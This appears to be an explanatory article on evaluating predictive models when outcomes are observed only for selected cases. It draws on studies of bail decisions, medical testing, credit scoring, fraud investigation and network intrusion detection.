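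Contraction provides no evidence about the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. The model might rate some of them as safe, but nobody can check whether they are. So the test can evaluate a model that recommends jailing additional people, but not one that replaces the judge and could release people the judge would have jailed. Rambachan and colleagues similarly point out that this kind of evaluation reports a single failure rate for an algorithm when the data are consistent with a range of rates.

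### Bail in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of the 758,027 defendants whose release they decided, and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. The model was a large set of small decision trees, trained only on released defendants. It used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

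On released defendants held out of training, its AUROC was 0.707. That modest score doesn't show whether the model could improve on the judges, because that also depends on how well the judges already rank defendants by risk. Even a worse model would help if they released people at random. The results for the riskiest defendants are more informative. The model predicted a 62.6% chance of failing to appear for the 1% of defendants it ranked riskiest. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

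The judges may have known the risk but disliked jailing people. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only judges who worked in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these comparisons, defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to the judge's leniency. The most lenient group released 82.9% of defendants, and the other four groups' release rates were 6.6 to 22.3 percentage points lower. The table compares jailing more defendants as the stricter judges did with jailing more in the order of the model's ranking.

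| Compared with the most lenient group | Second most lenient group | Average of the four stricter groups |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in share jailed | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Fall in failures to appear, judges' choices | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall in failures to appear, model's choices | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Increase in jailing the model needs to match the judges | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

The judges in the second group could have drawn all the extra defendants they jailed from the riskiest 12%. Only a third came from that 12%, and the rest had lower predicted risk. So besides setting a high bar for jail, the judges ranked defendants differently from the model, and the outcomes supported the model's ranking.

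This is good evidence that a model trained on released defendants can pick out high-risk people among those that stricter judges would jail. But the model had the advantage of training on similar defendants whom lenient judges had released, so it did not have to make predictions about a kind of person missing from its training data. Even the most lenient group of judges jailed 17.1% of defendants, and the test leaves those defendants out.

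Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model made every decision. Failures to appear would fall by 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or 41.8% fewer people would be in jail with the same number of failures. The model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. This requires a stronger assumption, that the two groups would behave alike. If the jailed defendants were riskier in ways the records don't show, the estimated gains are too large. The researchers varied this assumption and found similar results even when they made the hidden differences fairly extreme.

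They also tested whether the judges' extra information was useful. They trained a second model to imitate the judges using the recorded characteristics, then released defendants starting with those it predicted judges were most likely to release. This model did much better than the real judges. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, whether a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood, seems on average to have made their decisions worse.

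A judge may also weigh things other than the risk of a missed court date, so a decision that looks like a mistake may reflect those preferences. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) reanalysed the New York data using a method by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which allows for such preferences and for private information, to identify decisions that no accurate prediction could justify. Using this method, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This claim is more cautious than the 24.7% because it concerns the judges' errors and doesn't require knowing how well a model would do in their place.

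### Verification bias

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate a cheap test for a disease. They need to know who really has the disease, but finding out may take a biopsy or another invasive examination that doctors order for only some patients. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed the resulting error, now called *verification bias*, in their 1983 paper *Assessment of diagnostic tests when disease verification is subject to selection bias*.

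Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A cheap test flags 60 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Doctors then order a definitive examination for 80% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others.

| | Diseased, all | Diseased, examined | Healthy, all | Healthy, examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test positive | 60 | 48 | 90 | 72 |
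| Cheap test negative | 40 | 4 | 810 | 81 |
| Share that the test flags | 60% | 92% | 10% | 47% |

Among the examined patients, the test seems to find nearly every case of the disease and to raise far too many false alarms. Both impressions are wrong because few patients with a negative result had the definitive examination. The test appears to rank patients about as well among the examined patients (AUROC 0.73) as among all patients (0.75).

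If doctors decide whom to examine using only the cheap test's result, reweighting corrects the estimate. Dividing 48 by 0.8 and 4 by 0.1 recovers the original 60 and 40. But a doctor who examines someone after a negative result usually has another reason to do so. If those patients were the sickest-looking and 12 of them had the disease instead of 4, the same calculation would give 120 missed cases and a recall of 33%.

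### Heart attacks in untested patients

Some missed diagnoses become apparent later. A patient whom a doctor sends home without testing may have a heart attack the following week, which may then appear in hospital records or on a death certificate. In 2022, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer used such records to look for heart attacks that emergency doctors had missed. Rambachan and colleagues describe this approach as using a patient's later health in place of the test result that nobody obtained. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also used the fact that a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on the shift and the day of the week, much as a defendant's chance of release depends partly on the judge.

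Later events provide evidence about patients whom no doctor examined, but contraction provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge jails. However, a missed condition may not cause visible harm, and a patient may die within a month from an unrelated cause.

Schubert and colleagues used later events to test models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The patients came to the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital. In 2,437 visits, doctors went on to examine the heart's arteries through a thin tube, a procedure called catheterisation. In another 65,854 visits, they ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on catheterised patients to predict whether doctors would then insert a stent or perform a bypass. On other catheterised patients, the models' AUROC was between 0.740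 and 0.770. Among untested patients, their AUROC for a serious heart-related event within 30 days was between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients who had an event tended to have lower scores than those who did not.

This comparison changes the outcome as well as the patients, so some decline was likely. Performance worse than guessing is harder to explain. Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that ECGs show some heart disease clearly and some hardly at all, and a patient with a normal ECG usually has a catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as symptoms or a blood test. The normal ECGs in the training data therefore come mostly from patients who are ill in a way the ECG cannot show, and a model trained only on these data learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger.

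In one version of their simulation, 70% of the disease does not show on the ECG, and doctors test 90% of patients who have a warning sign that is not available to the model. Among patients without the sign, doctors test from 5% of those with the most normal ECGs to 90% of those with the most abnormal ones. The simulation's settings imply the following disease rates.

| | All patients | Tested | Untested |
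|---|---|---|---|
| Most normal ECG | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal ECG | 56% | 56% | 56% |

A model that perfectly estimates risk among tested patients will rank the most normal ECG as riskier than the most abnormal one, although the opposite is true among untested patients. The model's AUROC among the simulated untested patients was 0.38.

Reweighting patients according to their chance of being tested, given their ECG, made no difference. It gives every tested patient with the same ECG the same weight, so 75% of those with the most normal ECG are still ill. When Schubert and colleagues also used the hidden warning sign to calculate the weights, the AUROC rose to 0.638, although the model's only input was still the ECG. A hospital could do this only if it had recorded whatever made its doctors order the test.

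Training only on disease that the ECG can show worked equally well in the simulation and did not require knowing why doctors tested anyone. To try this on real patients, Schubert and colleagues trained models on a Chinese dataset of 18,909 people, all of whom had had their arteries examined, and applied them to the untested patients at the first hospital. A model trained to recognise blocked arteries, which often show clearly on an ECG, had an AUROC of 0.709 for events within 30 days. Of the tenth of patients with the lowest scores, 2.7% had an event, compared with 30.5% of the tenth with the highest. A model trained on unstable angina, in which the heart lacks blood but the muscle has not died, had an AUROC of 0.310.

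The result for unstable angina may have a simpler explanation. In the Chinese data, the labels for unstable angina and heart attack almost never overlap. A model that learns to pick out unstable angina therefore also learns to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack, and would rank those patients as safe wherever it was used. Even among the catheterised patients, its AUROC for 30-day events was 0.402, which is worse than chance. The success of the blocked-artery model is more useful evidence. It suggests that a detector can find untested cases if it is trained on a kind of failure that leaves a trace in its inputs. It would still miss patients whose disease leaves no such trace.

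### A known total

Sometimes public-health statistics show roughly how common a disease is in the whole population, even though nobody knows which of the untested people have it. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, built this into a model of breast cancer among 54,746 younger women in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram and about 3% of those had a cancer diagnosis. If 2% of all the women have cancer, the rate among the untested half must be

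$$\frac{0.02 - 0.51 \times 0.03}{0.49} \approx 0.01,$$

or about 1%.

The total doesn't show which untested women are at risk. To estimate that, Balachandar and colleagues assumed that the chance of a test rises with a woman's true risk, including any risk her doctor can see but the data don't record. They also assumed that certain features affect testing only through risk. For example, a taller woman may be more likely to get cancer, but doctors would not test her more often than a shorter woman with the same risk. They did not assume this for age, genetic risk, ethnicity or deprivation, which might affect who gets tested for reasons other than risk.

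Without the known total, the model's estimate of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. British screening normally starts at 50, so the youngest women who had mammograms often had a special reason for having one, and their cancer rate was unusually high. Including the known total corrected the estimate by ruling out a high rate among the many young women who had no mammogram.

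The researchers then checked the model on untested women who came back for a later visit. Among the fifth it ranked riskiest, 4.1% were diagnosed with cancer during follow-up, compared with 1.6% of the fifth it ranked safest. The AUROC was 0.63, which is typical for breast-cancer models with similar inputs. It was the same among tested women, which is encouraging because the untested women had no labels. However, the check covers only women who returned, and some of their cancers may have begun after the original ten years.

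This approach needs a reliable total from an outside source. The 2% came from published statistics on breast-cancer incidence, which count only diagnosed cancers. Those statistics may be accurate enough for a disease that is usually diagnosed eventually. Where most failures are never found, official totals would be too low, and a model built around them would learn to treat unexamined cases as safe.

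### Experts who always agree

Both contraction and reweighting need some variation in whom people examine, and sometimes there is none. New Hampshire, for example, may bar defendants arrested for murder from release before trial, whoever the judge is. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) suggest that if experts nearly always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, they are probably right, so a developer can use their judgement as the missing label.

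De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and only an investigated case shows whether the authorities later removed the child from home. The researchers trained one model to predict the staff's decisions. When this model gave a call less than a 5% chance of investigation, they added the case to the risk model's training data with the label "no removal". They then trained the risk model on the investigated cases and these additions.

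On the real data, overall performance did not change, probably because staff were rarely that certain about dismissing a call. The method did help in a partly artificial version of the data, which De-Arteaga and colleagues created by labeling every dismissed call harmless. In that version, a model trained only on investigated cases gave high scores to some calls that the simulated staff had confidently and correctly dismissed. This result shows that a model can learn what experts know when the experts are right, but it is not evidence that they are right.

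If experts all overlook the same kind of failure, this method labels those failures as normal and trains the detector to overlook them too. De-Arteaga and colleagues left the effect of shared misconceptions to later work. In the follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), a method of this kind performed best in simulations with selective labels in every case except its failure mode. The method therefore suits cases that experts dismiss for a good and well-understood reason. It could easily do more harm than leaving the labels blank when the goal is to find failures that every expert has missed.

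### Bounds on a credit score

When none of these assumptions is convincing, an analyst can report a range. Rambachan and colleagues' loan study used 372,346 applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia, of which about a third led to a loan. The researchers assumed that applicants without a loan were at least as likely to default as borrowers with the same recorded features, and at most $\Gamma$ times as likely. (Here $\Gamma$ limits the ratio of the probabilities, rather than the ratio of the odds as in the earlier table.)

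With $\Gamma = 1$, which means no hidden differences, the credit score's AUROC was 0.637. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, it could range from 0.575 to 0.705. So if hidden differences are no larger than that, the score still ranks applicants better than chance, though possibly not by much.

Hidden differences would have to be larger still to remove the gap in accuracy between income groups. Among borrowers, the score's average squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes. This gap could disappear across all applicants only if those without loans were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

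The choice of $\Gamma$ also affects who would get a loan. Rambachan and colleagues built a more cautious score by assigning each applicant the highest default risk that $\Gamma = 2$ allows. If the bank lent only to the third of applicants with the lowest predicted risk, switching to this score would reverse the decision for 10.1% of all applications. Nobody can tell from the bank's records which of the two scores would lead to fewer defaults. The bounds also depend on overlap, because if the bank had always refused a certain kind of applicant, there would be no default rate to multiply by $\Gamma$.

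## Fraud investigations that follow the model's own suspicions

A bail model learns from decisions that judges made without it. A fraud model often chooses its own future training data. Banks and insurers receive far more cases than they can investigate, so they typically repeat the same cycle:

1. The model scores the new cases.
2. Investigators examine the cases with the highest scores.
3. Each examined case gets a label, fraud or genuine.
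4. The developer adds the new labels to the training data and retrains the model.

In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) replayed this cycle on 12 million transactions from the payment company Worldline. Each day, customers made about 200,000 transactions and investigators could check only 100 cards. Investigators had good reason to start with the highest-scoring cards, because 62% of the cards that scored above 0.99 were compromised, compared with 0.13% of all cards.

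### How a low score lasts

The cycle corrects scores that are too high. If the model overrates some kind of case, investigators examine many such cases and find little fraud, and the next round of training lowers the score. But if the model underrates a kind of case, nobody examines it, so there are no new labels to raise the score.

Suppose an insurer can investigate 50 claims a month and receives more than 50 each of car and home claims. Hundreds of past investigations show that 20% of car claims are fraudulent. The true rate for home claims is 30%, but the insurer has investigated only ten of them and found one fraud. (With a true rate of 30%, ten investigations turn up at most one fraud about 15% of the time.) The model therefore estimates the rate for home claims at 10%, and the insurer uses all 50 investigations on car claims every month. It finds about 10 frauds a month, but would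 find about 15 if it investigated home claims instead. Because it investigates no more home claims, the model's estimate for them stays at 10%, even as the estimate for car claims becomes more precise.

The error is permanent because the insurer always makes the same choice. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) cites earlier work showing that a fixed cut-off on a model's score can keep later policies worse than they could be.

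A model trained on an older system's decisions can also miss the fraud that system missed. Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food-delivery company in *Argo-Bench*, so they knew which couriers were stealing orders. In the first half of the year, the company's fraud software warned 659 couriers and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it left active were thieves too. The AI model GPT-6 Astra then had to find thieves among 308 couriers whom the software had warned in the second half of the year and never deactivated. Astra trained classifiers mainly on the software's earlier decisions, and they reached an AUROC of 0.932 measured against those decisions. Astra then deactivated one courier and caught none of the 78 thieves it was supposed to find.

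The 308 included only couriers the software had not caught, so a classifier that copied the software perfectly would have cleared them all. Astra's instructions had recommended the software's history as a guide. Given shorter instructions without that advice, Astra compared delivery evidence with the destination buildings and caught 40 of the 78, without deactivating any innocent courier. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, and Astra had applied cost thresholds after scoring the couriers, so the labels may not explain the whole failure. Both times, however, the data contained the evidence that separated thieves from honest couriers.

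### Consistent selection strategies

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study when an insurer that chooses which claims to investigate will eventually learn how fraud depends on a claim's features. In their model, a claim with features $x$ is fraudulent with probability $g(x'\theta)$, where $\theta$ is a list of unknown weights, one for each feature, and $g$ is a known curve that turns the weighted sum into a probability. The insurer starts with a belief about $\theta$ and updates it after each investigation.

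A *selection strategy* is a rule that uses the results so far to decide which features the next investigated claim should have, possibly with some randomness. It is *consistent* if the insurer's beliefs close in on the true weights. Formally, if $\pi_n$ is the belief after $n$ investigations, then for every continuous and bounded function $h$,

$$\int h(\vartheta)\,\pi_n(\vartheta)\,d\vartheta \;\to\; h(\theta)$$

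with probability 1.

Revelas and colleagues prove that if the choice of claim depends only on past results, the insurer can update its beliefs, or fit the weights by maximum likelihood, using the same formulas as if it had picked claims at random. They also prove that a strategy is consistent if an endless record of its investigations would be enough to work out $\theta$. That is hard to check for a real strategy, so they suggest a more practical condition, which they conjecture but do not prove. The average of $xx'$ over the investigated claims should converge to an invertible matrix. Roughly, the investigated claims must keep varying enough to separate the effect of each feature from the others.

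Revelas and colleagues' main simulation has two features, each between 0 and 1, and both true weights equal 1. The insurer initially expects weights of 2 and 1. The researchers ran each strategy 50 times, with 1,000 investigations per run.

- *Highest score:* the insurer always investigated claims with both features at 1. Such claims carry information only about the sum of the two weights. A sum of 2 fits weights of 1.5 and 0.5 just as well as the true ones, and the estimates settled on wrong values.
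- *Randomised:* the insurer picked claims with probability proportional to their predicted chance of fraud. The chosen claims varied, and the estimates settled on the true weights. That this strategy is consistent is a finding from simulation, and a proof is still missing.

The wrong weights do no immediate harm in this example. Claims with both features at 1 really are the most likely to be fraudulent, at 88%, and the simulated insurer never runs out of them. But the error would lead to worse choices if the insurer initially expected the second weight to be −1 and its beliefs about the two weights were independent. It would always choose claims with the first feature at 1 and the second at 0, which provide no information about the second weight. Its estimate would stay at −1, and 73% of its investigations would find fraud instead of 88%. Revelas and colleagues did not simulate this case,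 but it follows from their model.

They also compared the randomised strategy with *Thompson sampling*, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. It divided the claims into 50 groups and tracked a range of plausible fraud rates for each. Before every investigation, it drew one plausible rate per group and picked a claim from the group with the highest draw, so a group that investigators knew little about could still be chosen. In this simulation, the true chance of fraud depended on a single feature, falling from 50% at one end to about 0.2% at the other. After 1,000 investigations, the randomised strategy had learned the whole curve. Thompson sampling had learned the high rates but not the low ones, because it rarely chose claims from the low-rate groups.

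The comparison favours the randomised strategy because it was given the correct shape of the curve and had to estimate only one number, while Thompson sampling had to estimate 50. A real insurer doesn't know the shape, and the one it assumes is likely to be wrong for an unfamiliar kind of fraud. An insurer that wants to catch fraud also doesn't need precise estimates for groups that contain almost none.

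### Labels that arrive late

Even a fraud that somebody will eventually catch looks genuine until then. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured this delay in a working card-fraud system. Investigators blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. A bank that retrained its model after one day and treated every unblocked card as genuine would mislabel about 70% of the compromised cards.

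The delay also depends on the model, because investigators first check the alerts it scores as riskiest. Suppose criminals compromise 1,000 cards in a day, 500 in a familiar way and 500 in an unfamiliar way that gets lower scores. If investigators confirm 50% of the familiar cases within a day and 10% of the unfamiliar ones, they produce 250 labels for the familiar kind and 50 for the unfamiliar kind. A model trained on those labels will probably keep giving the unfamiliar kind low scores.

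Waiting until investigators have confirmed all 1,000 would remove this distortion, but the model would then be a week or more out of date. As a compromise, Carcillo and colleagues' system for scoring cards averages two classifiers, one trained on older transactions whose labels are mostly final and one trained on recent alerts. The recent labels help the system keep up with changes in fraud, but they cover only cases the system itself flagged.

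### Blocked applications that count as fraud

According to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, banks commonly label blocked account applications as fraud and train the next model on them, although nobody verifies the labels. In this version of the cycle, scores that are too high don't get corrected either.

Most of the resulting labels can be wrong when fraud is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the model blocks 50 of them and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones.

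| | Fraudulent | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked, so labelled as fraud | 50 | 495 |
| Accepted | 50 | 9,405 |

The bank later discovers the 50 frauds it accepted, which brings its total to 595 fraud labels, but 495 of these (83%) belong to genuine applicants. Suppose similar people apply again, and the bank sets its new threshold to block 5% of the applications that it believes are genuine. It counts blocking the 495 applicants who resemble the mislabeled ones as a success, and it also blocks 5% of the other 9,405 genuine applicants, or about 470 more. The real false-positive rate is now almost 10%, while the bank's own figure is still 5%.

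*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* tested this on more than 500,000 applications to a large retail bank and held back the true labels for comparison. The threshold was meant to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. Over four rounds of training on the reused labels, the actual rate roughly tripled, and it reached 30% among older applicants.

The bank could avoid this by accepting a few of the applications it would normally block. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* describes how the payment company Stripe added randomness to such decisions, which produces unbiased training data. In the example above, accepting a random 5% of the blocked applications would let in two or three frauds and about 25 genuine customers, which would be enough to show that most of the people the bank blocks are genuine.

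### Eight years without a label

Corporate fraud takes much longer to surface than card fraud. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, collected records of Chinese listed companies from 2003 to 2020 and linked companies that shared directors or did business with each other. Regulators announced only 30% of the known frauds in the year they happened. On the main market, half of the cases took at least two years to be announced, and the slowest took 16.

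Wang and colleagues wanted to test their detector on reliable labels. Only 2.2% of cases had taken more than eight years to surface, so they assumed a company's record was clean if it had gone at least eight years without a fraud label. They took all the non-frauds in their test set from such records but did not filter the training data.

But a fraud has a recorded delay only if regulators eventually announced it, so the 2.2% says nothing about frauds that nobody ever catches. Let $q$ be the share of frauds that stay hidden permanently. The share still hidden after eight years is then

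$$q + 0.022\,(1-q).$$

If regulators eventually catch every fraud, this is 2.2%. If they never catch 60% of frauds, it is about 61%. The recorded delays could be identical in both cases, so we can't use them to set an upper limit on $q$, the share of frauds that are never caught.

The figure is probably too low even for frauds that regulators catch, because the records stop in 2020. A fraud from 2015 can appear in them only if its delay was five years or less. If companies committed the same number of frauds each year, half would date from 2012 or later, too recent for a delay of more than eight years to appear in the records.

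This also limits what we can learn about the detector from the test. For each company, Wang and colleagues' method estimates the chance that a fraud would stay hidden and adjusts the training to compensate. This raised the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.782 on the main market, with smaller gains on the other two. The labels reflect only the product of the fraud rate and the catch rate, so separating the two depends on the method's assumptions. And because regulators caught all the frauds in the test set, a higher AUROC doesn't show that the detector has become better at finding hidden ones.

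The announcement dates would allow a harder test. A developer could train a detector on only the labels that existed in, say, 2012, and check whether it finds earlier frauds that regulators announced after that year. Those frauds were still uncaught in 2012, although someone eventually caught them.

### What random checks cost

A fraud manager may object that random investigations waste scarce staff time, and there is evidence for this. When Carcillo and colleagues used 5 of the 100 daily checks on random transactions, the system did significantly worse than when all 100 were used on the highest-scoring transactions. Using the five on transactions the model was unsure about didn't improve results either.

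Choosing cases in proportion to their scores can miss even more fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one claim in a batch of 100. One claim has a 50% chance of being fraudulent, and the other 99 have a 1% chance each. Investigating the claim with the highest score finds fraud half the time. Under Revelas and colleagues' randomised strategy, the insurer picks the suspicious claim only about a third of the time and finds fraud in 17% of investigations.

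But the card experiment gave random checks little chance to prove useful. About 0.2% of the transactions were fraudulent, so five random checks a day for 60 days would find less than one fraud on average, too few for any model to learn a new kind of fraud. The experiment also measured performance over the same 60 days, while the benefit claimed for random checks comes later.

Suppose the insurer with 50 investigations a month moves five of them to randomly chosen home claims. If its 10% estimate for home claims is right, it will catch on average half a fraud fewer each month, or four fewer over eight months. By then it will have investigated 40 home claims and found about four frauds if the rate is 10%, or about 12 if the rate is 30%. If the rate is 30%, it can switch all 50 investigations to home claims and catch five more frauds every month. The trade-off is much worse when fraud is as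 rare as it is among card transactions.

Random checks can reduce the total workload. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) simulated a company that automatically approves low-scoring online payments only where random audits give good evidence that less than 2% of them are fraudulent. Analysts review the rest.

| Share of payments audited at random | Share that people review in total |
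|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With a 5% audit rate, the company had too little evidence to approve as many payments automatically, so analysts had more left to review. Above 10%, the audits took more work than they saved. These figures assume that audit results arrive after three days and that the fraud rate does not rise in the meantime. With a 10% audit rate, the company could automate 84% of decisions on average. When it allowed for a possible rise in the fraud rate of 0.05 percentage points a day, the average fell to 5%.

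Deng simulated the audits on a public dataset, and the best audit rate varied by type of payment. The simulated company also had far more staff for audits than Worldline did. Auditing 10% of 200,000 daily transactions would take 20,000 checks a day, and Worldline's investigators could manage 100.

With so few checks available, investigators might do better to look for unfamiliar frauds themselves. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes this approach, called guided learning, and warns that each investigator's searches introduce their own selection bias. Cardholders' complaints also reveal some low-scoring frauds. An insurer can't count on complaints when the fraudster is the customer, so it has more to gain from checking some low-scoring claims at random.

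## Network attacks of a kind absent from training

Researchers who study network attacks avoid part of the labelling problem by staging attacks. They build a test network, run ordinary activity on it, launch attacks at known times and record the traffic, so they know which connections were attacks even if no security tool detected them. They can then run a *held-out-type test*, in which they remove every example of one kind of attack from training and check how much of it the detector finds.

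Most of these detectors read *flows*, which are summaries of individual connections between two machines. A flow gives the connection's duration, the number and size of packets in each direction, and the time between packets, but not the packets' contents.

### More of the same

Many security tools use *signature detection*, which compares traffic with rules that describe known attacks, for example by a string of bytes that a certain piece of malware sends. New attacks usually get past these tools. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which the signature tool Snort detected 17% of the attacks that its rules did not cover.

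*Anomaly detection* models normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it, so in principle it needs no knowledge of attacks. A detector trained on both normal traffic and labelled attacks might learn what normal traffic looks like, or it might learn only what the labelled attacks look like, which would make it a more flexible signature tool.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning is much better at finding more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, but somebody looking for new attacks has only examples of normal traffic and has to assume that anything unlike them is an attack. Real traffic varies too much for that assumption to be safe, and an analyst has to spend time on every false alarm.

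### One family removed at a time

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) measured the difference. Zaro used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark recorded over five days. Removing duplicates left about 1.7 million flows. Zaro also removed addresses, ports and timestamps, which could have identified the attacks.

Two of the four detectors combine many decision trees (random forest and XGBoost), and two are neural networks (1D-CNN, a convolutional network, and FT-Transformer, a transformer for tabular data). Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of normal flows. Zaro also ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, which changed the sampled flows and the models' starting points.

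When trained on all six attack families, every detector found at least 99.9% of attack flows. That test is easy because flows from the same attack session appear in both the training and the test data. But three of the detectors found between 96.2% and 99.8% when Zaro trained them on the earliest 70% of each family and tested them on the rest. Zaro then removed one family at a time from the training data and retrained the detectors. The table shows the average share of the missing family's flows that each detector found.

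| Family removed from training | Test flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS (flooding a server from many machines) | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DoS (overloading a server from one machine) | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| PortScan (probing for open services) | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| BruteForce (guessing passwords) | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
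| Botnet (infected machines taking orders) | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| WebAttack (attacks on a website) | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| Average of the six | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Every detector caught DDoS attacks without having trained on them, probably because DDoS resembles the DoS attacks that were still in the training data. The neural networks found all of the DDoS flows when their training data included DoS attacks, but only about 4% of the DoS flows when it included DDoS attacks instead. This may be because the DoS traffic came from several tools and the DDoS traffic from only one, so the DoS examples were more varied.

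The averages also hide large differences between runs. The random forest found 81% to 85% of unseen port-scan flows with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three, so none of the five runs came close to its average of 48%. The FT-Transformer found 88% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The ordinary test gives no warning of this, since the random forest's detection of known attacks was 100.0% with every seed. (Zaro draws no conclusions about Botnet and WebAttack individually, because they have so few test flows.)

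A small neural network failed to detect port scans until it was trained on labelled examples of them. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) suggests that detectors miss scans because a single scanning flow looks like an ordinary client contacting a port, and a scan shows up only as a pattern over many flows. Santillana held out port scans from a different cleaned version of the same benchmark, and the network's AUROC on them was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. It rose to 0.99 when Santillana put labelled scans back into training, so single flows must contain enough information to identify most scans. The network had not learned from the other attacks which information to use.

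### AUROC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate

XGBoost's AUROC on unseen port scans was 0.949, which sounds excellent for a detector that found 10% of them. The two figures are compatible because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that no operator would choose. For example, suppose 10% of the scanning flows score above every normal flow, and each of the others scores above 94.3% of normal flows. The AUROC is then

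$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.943 \approx 0.949.$$

At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector flags only flows that score above 99% of normal flows, so it catches only the first 10%. To catch the rest, the operator would have to accept false alarms on almost 6% of normal flows. On a network with a million normal flows a day, that means nearly 60,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

Detectors with nearly the same AUROC can also differ greatly in how many attacks they find. The random forest had an average AUROC of 0.963 over the six held-out families and XGBoost had 0.966, but the random forest found almost twice as many attacks at the chosen threshold.

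Many operators would want a false-alarm rate below 1%. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection*, Bouke, Sayeed and colleagues (2026) trained a tree-based detector on the Monday-to-Thursday traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and tested it on Friday's, which contained three kinds of attack absent from the earlier days. The detector raised false alarms on 0.03% of normal flows and found 18.2% of DDoS flows, 0.1% of port-scan flows and no botnet flows. The perfect DDoS result in Zaro's table may therefore depend on the looser threshold, although Bouke and colleagues' detector was also trained without three attack families at once. When they replayed all of Friday's traffic, the AUROC was 0.86 and the detector found 8% of attack flows.

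Some other summary scores are even less informative. Bouke and colleagues also held out two rare attack families and tested on 159 flows from those families mixed with 182,177 normal ones. Their main detector found none of the attack flows. Its weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall and averages the result over normal and attack flows, was still 0.998 because nearly every flow was normal.

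### Altered attacks and models of normal traffic

Examples of truly new attacks are scarce, so developers sometimes test detectors on altered versions of known ones. Zaro had planned to do the same and included the held-out families only to check that altered attacks behaved like new ones. They did not, and the difference became the subject of the study.

Zaro altered the 42 features that an attacker can influence, such as packet sizes and timing, and searched for changes that would lower the detector's score. The changes could at most roughly double a typical feature's value. The table compares each detector's worst result under these alterations with its average on held-out families.

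| Detector | Altered known attacks | Held-out families | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 24 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 60 |
| 1D-CNN | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65 |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 72 |

Zaro also solved the evasion problem exactly for a sample of flows and found that almost none could evade the two tree-based detectors within the same limits, so a weak search doesn't explain the gap for those detectors. An altered attack stays close to the original, so this test measures how well a detector finds attacks like those it was trained on. The two tree-based detectors tie on altered attacks but are 36 points apart on new families.

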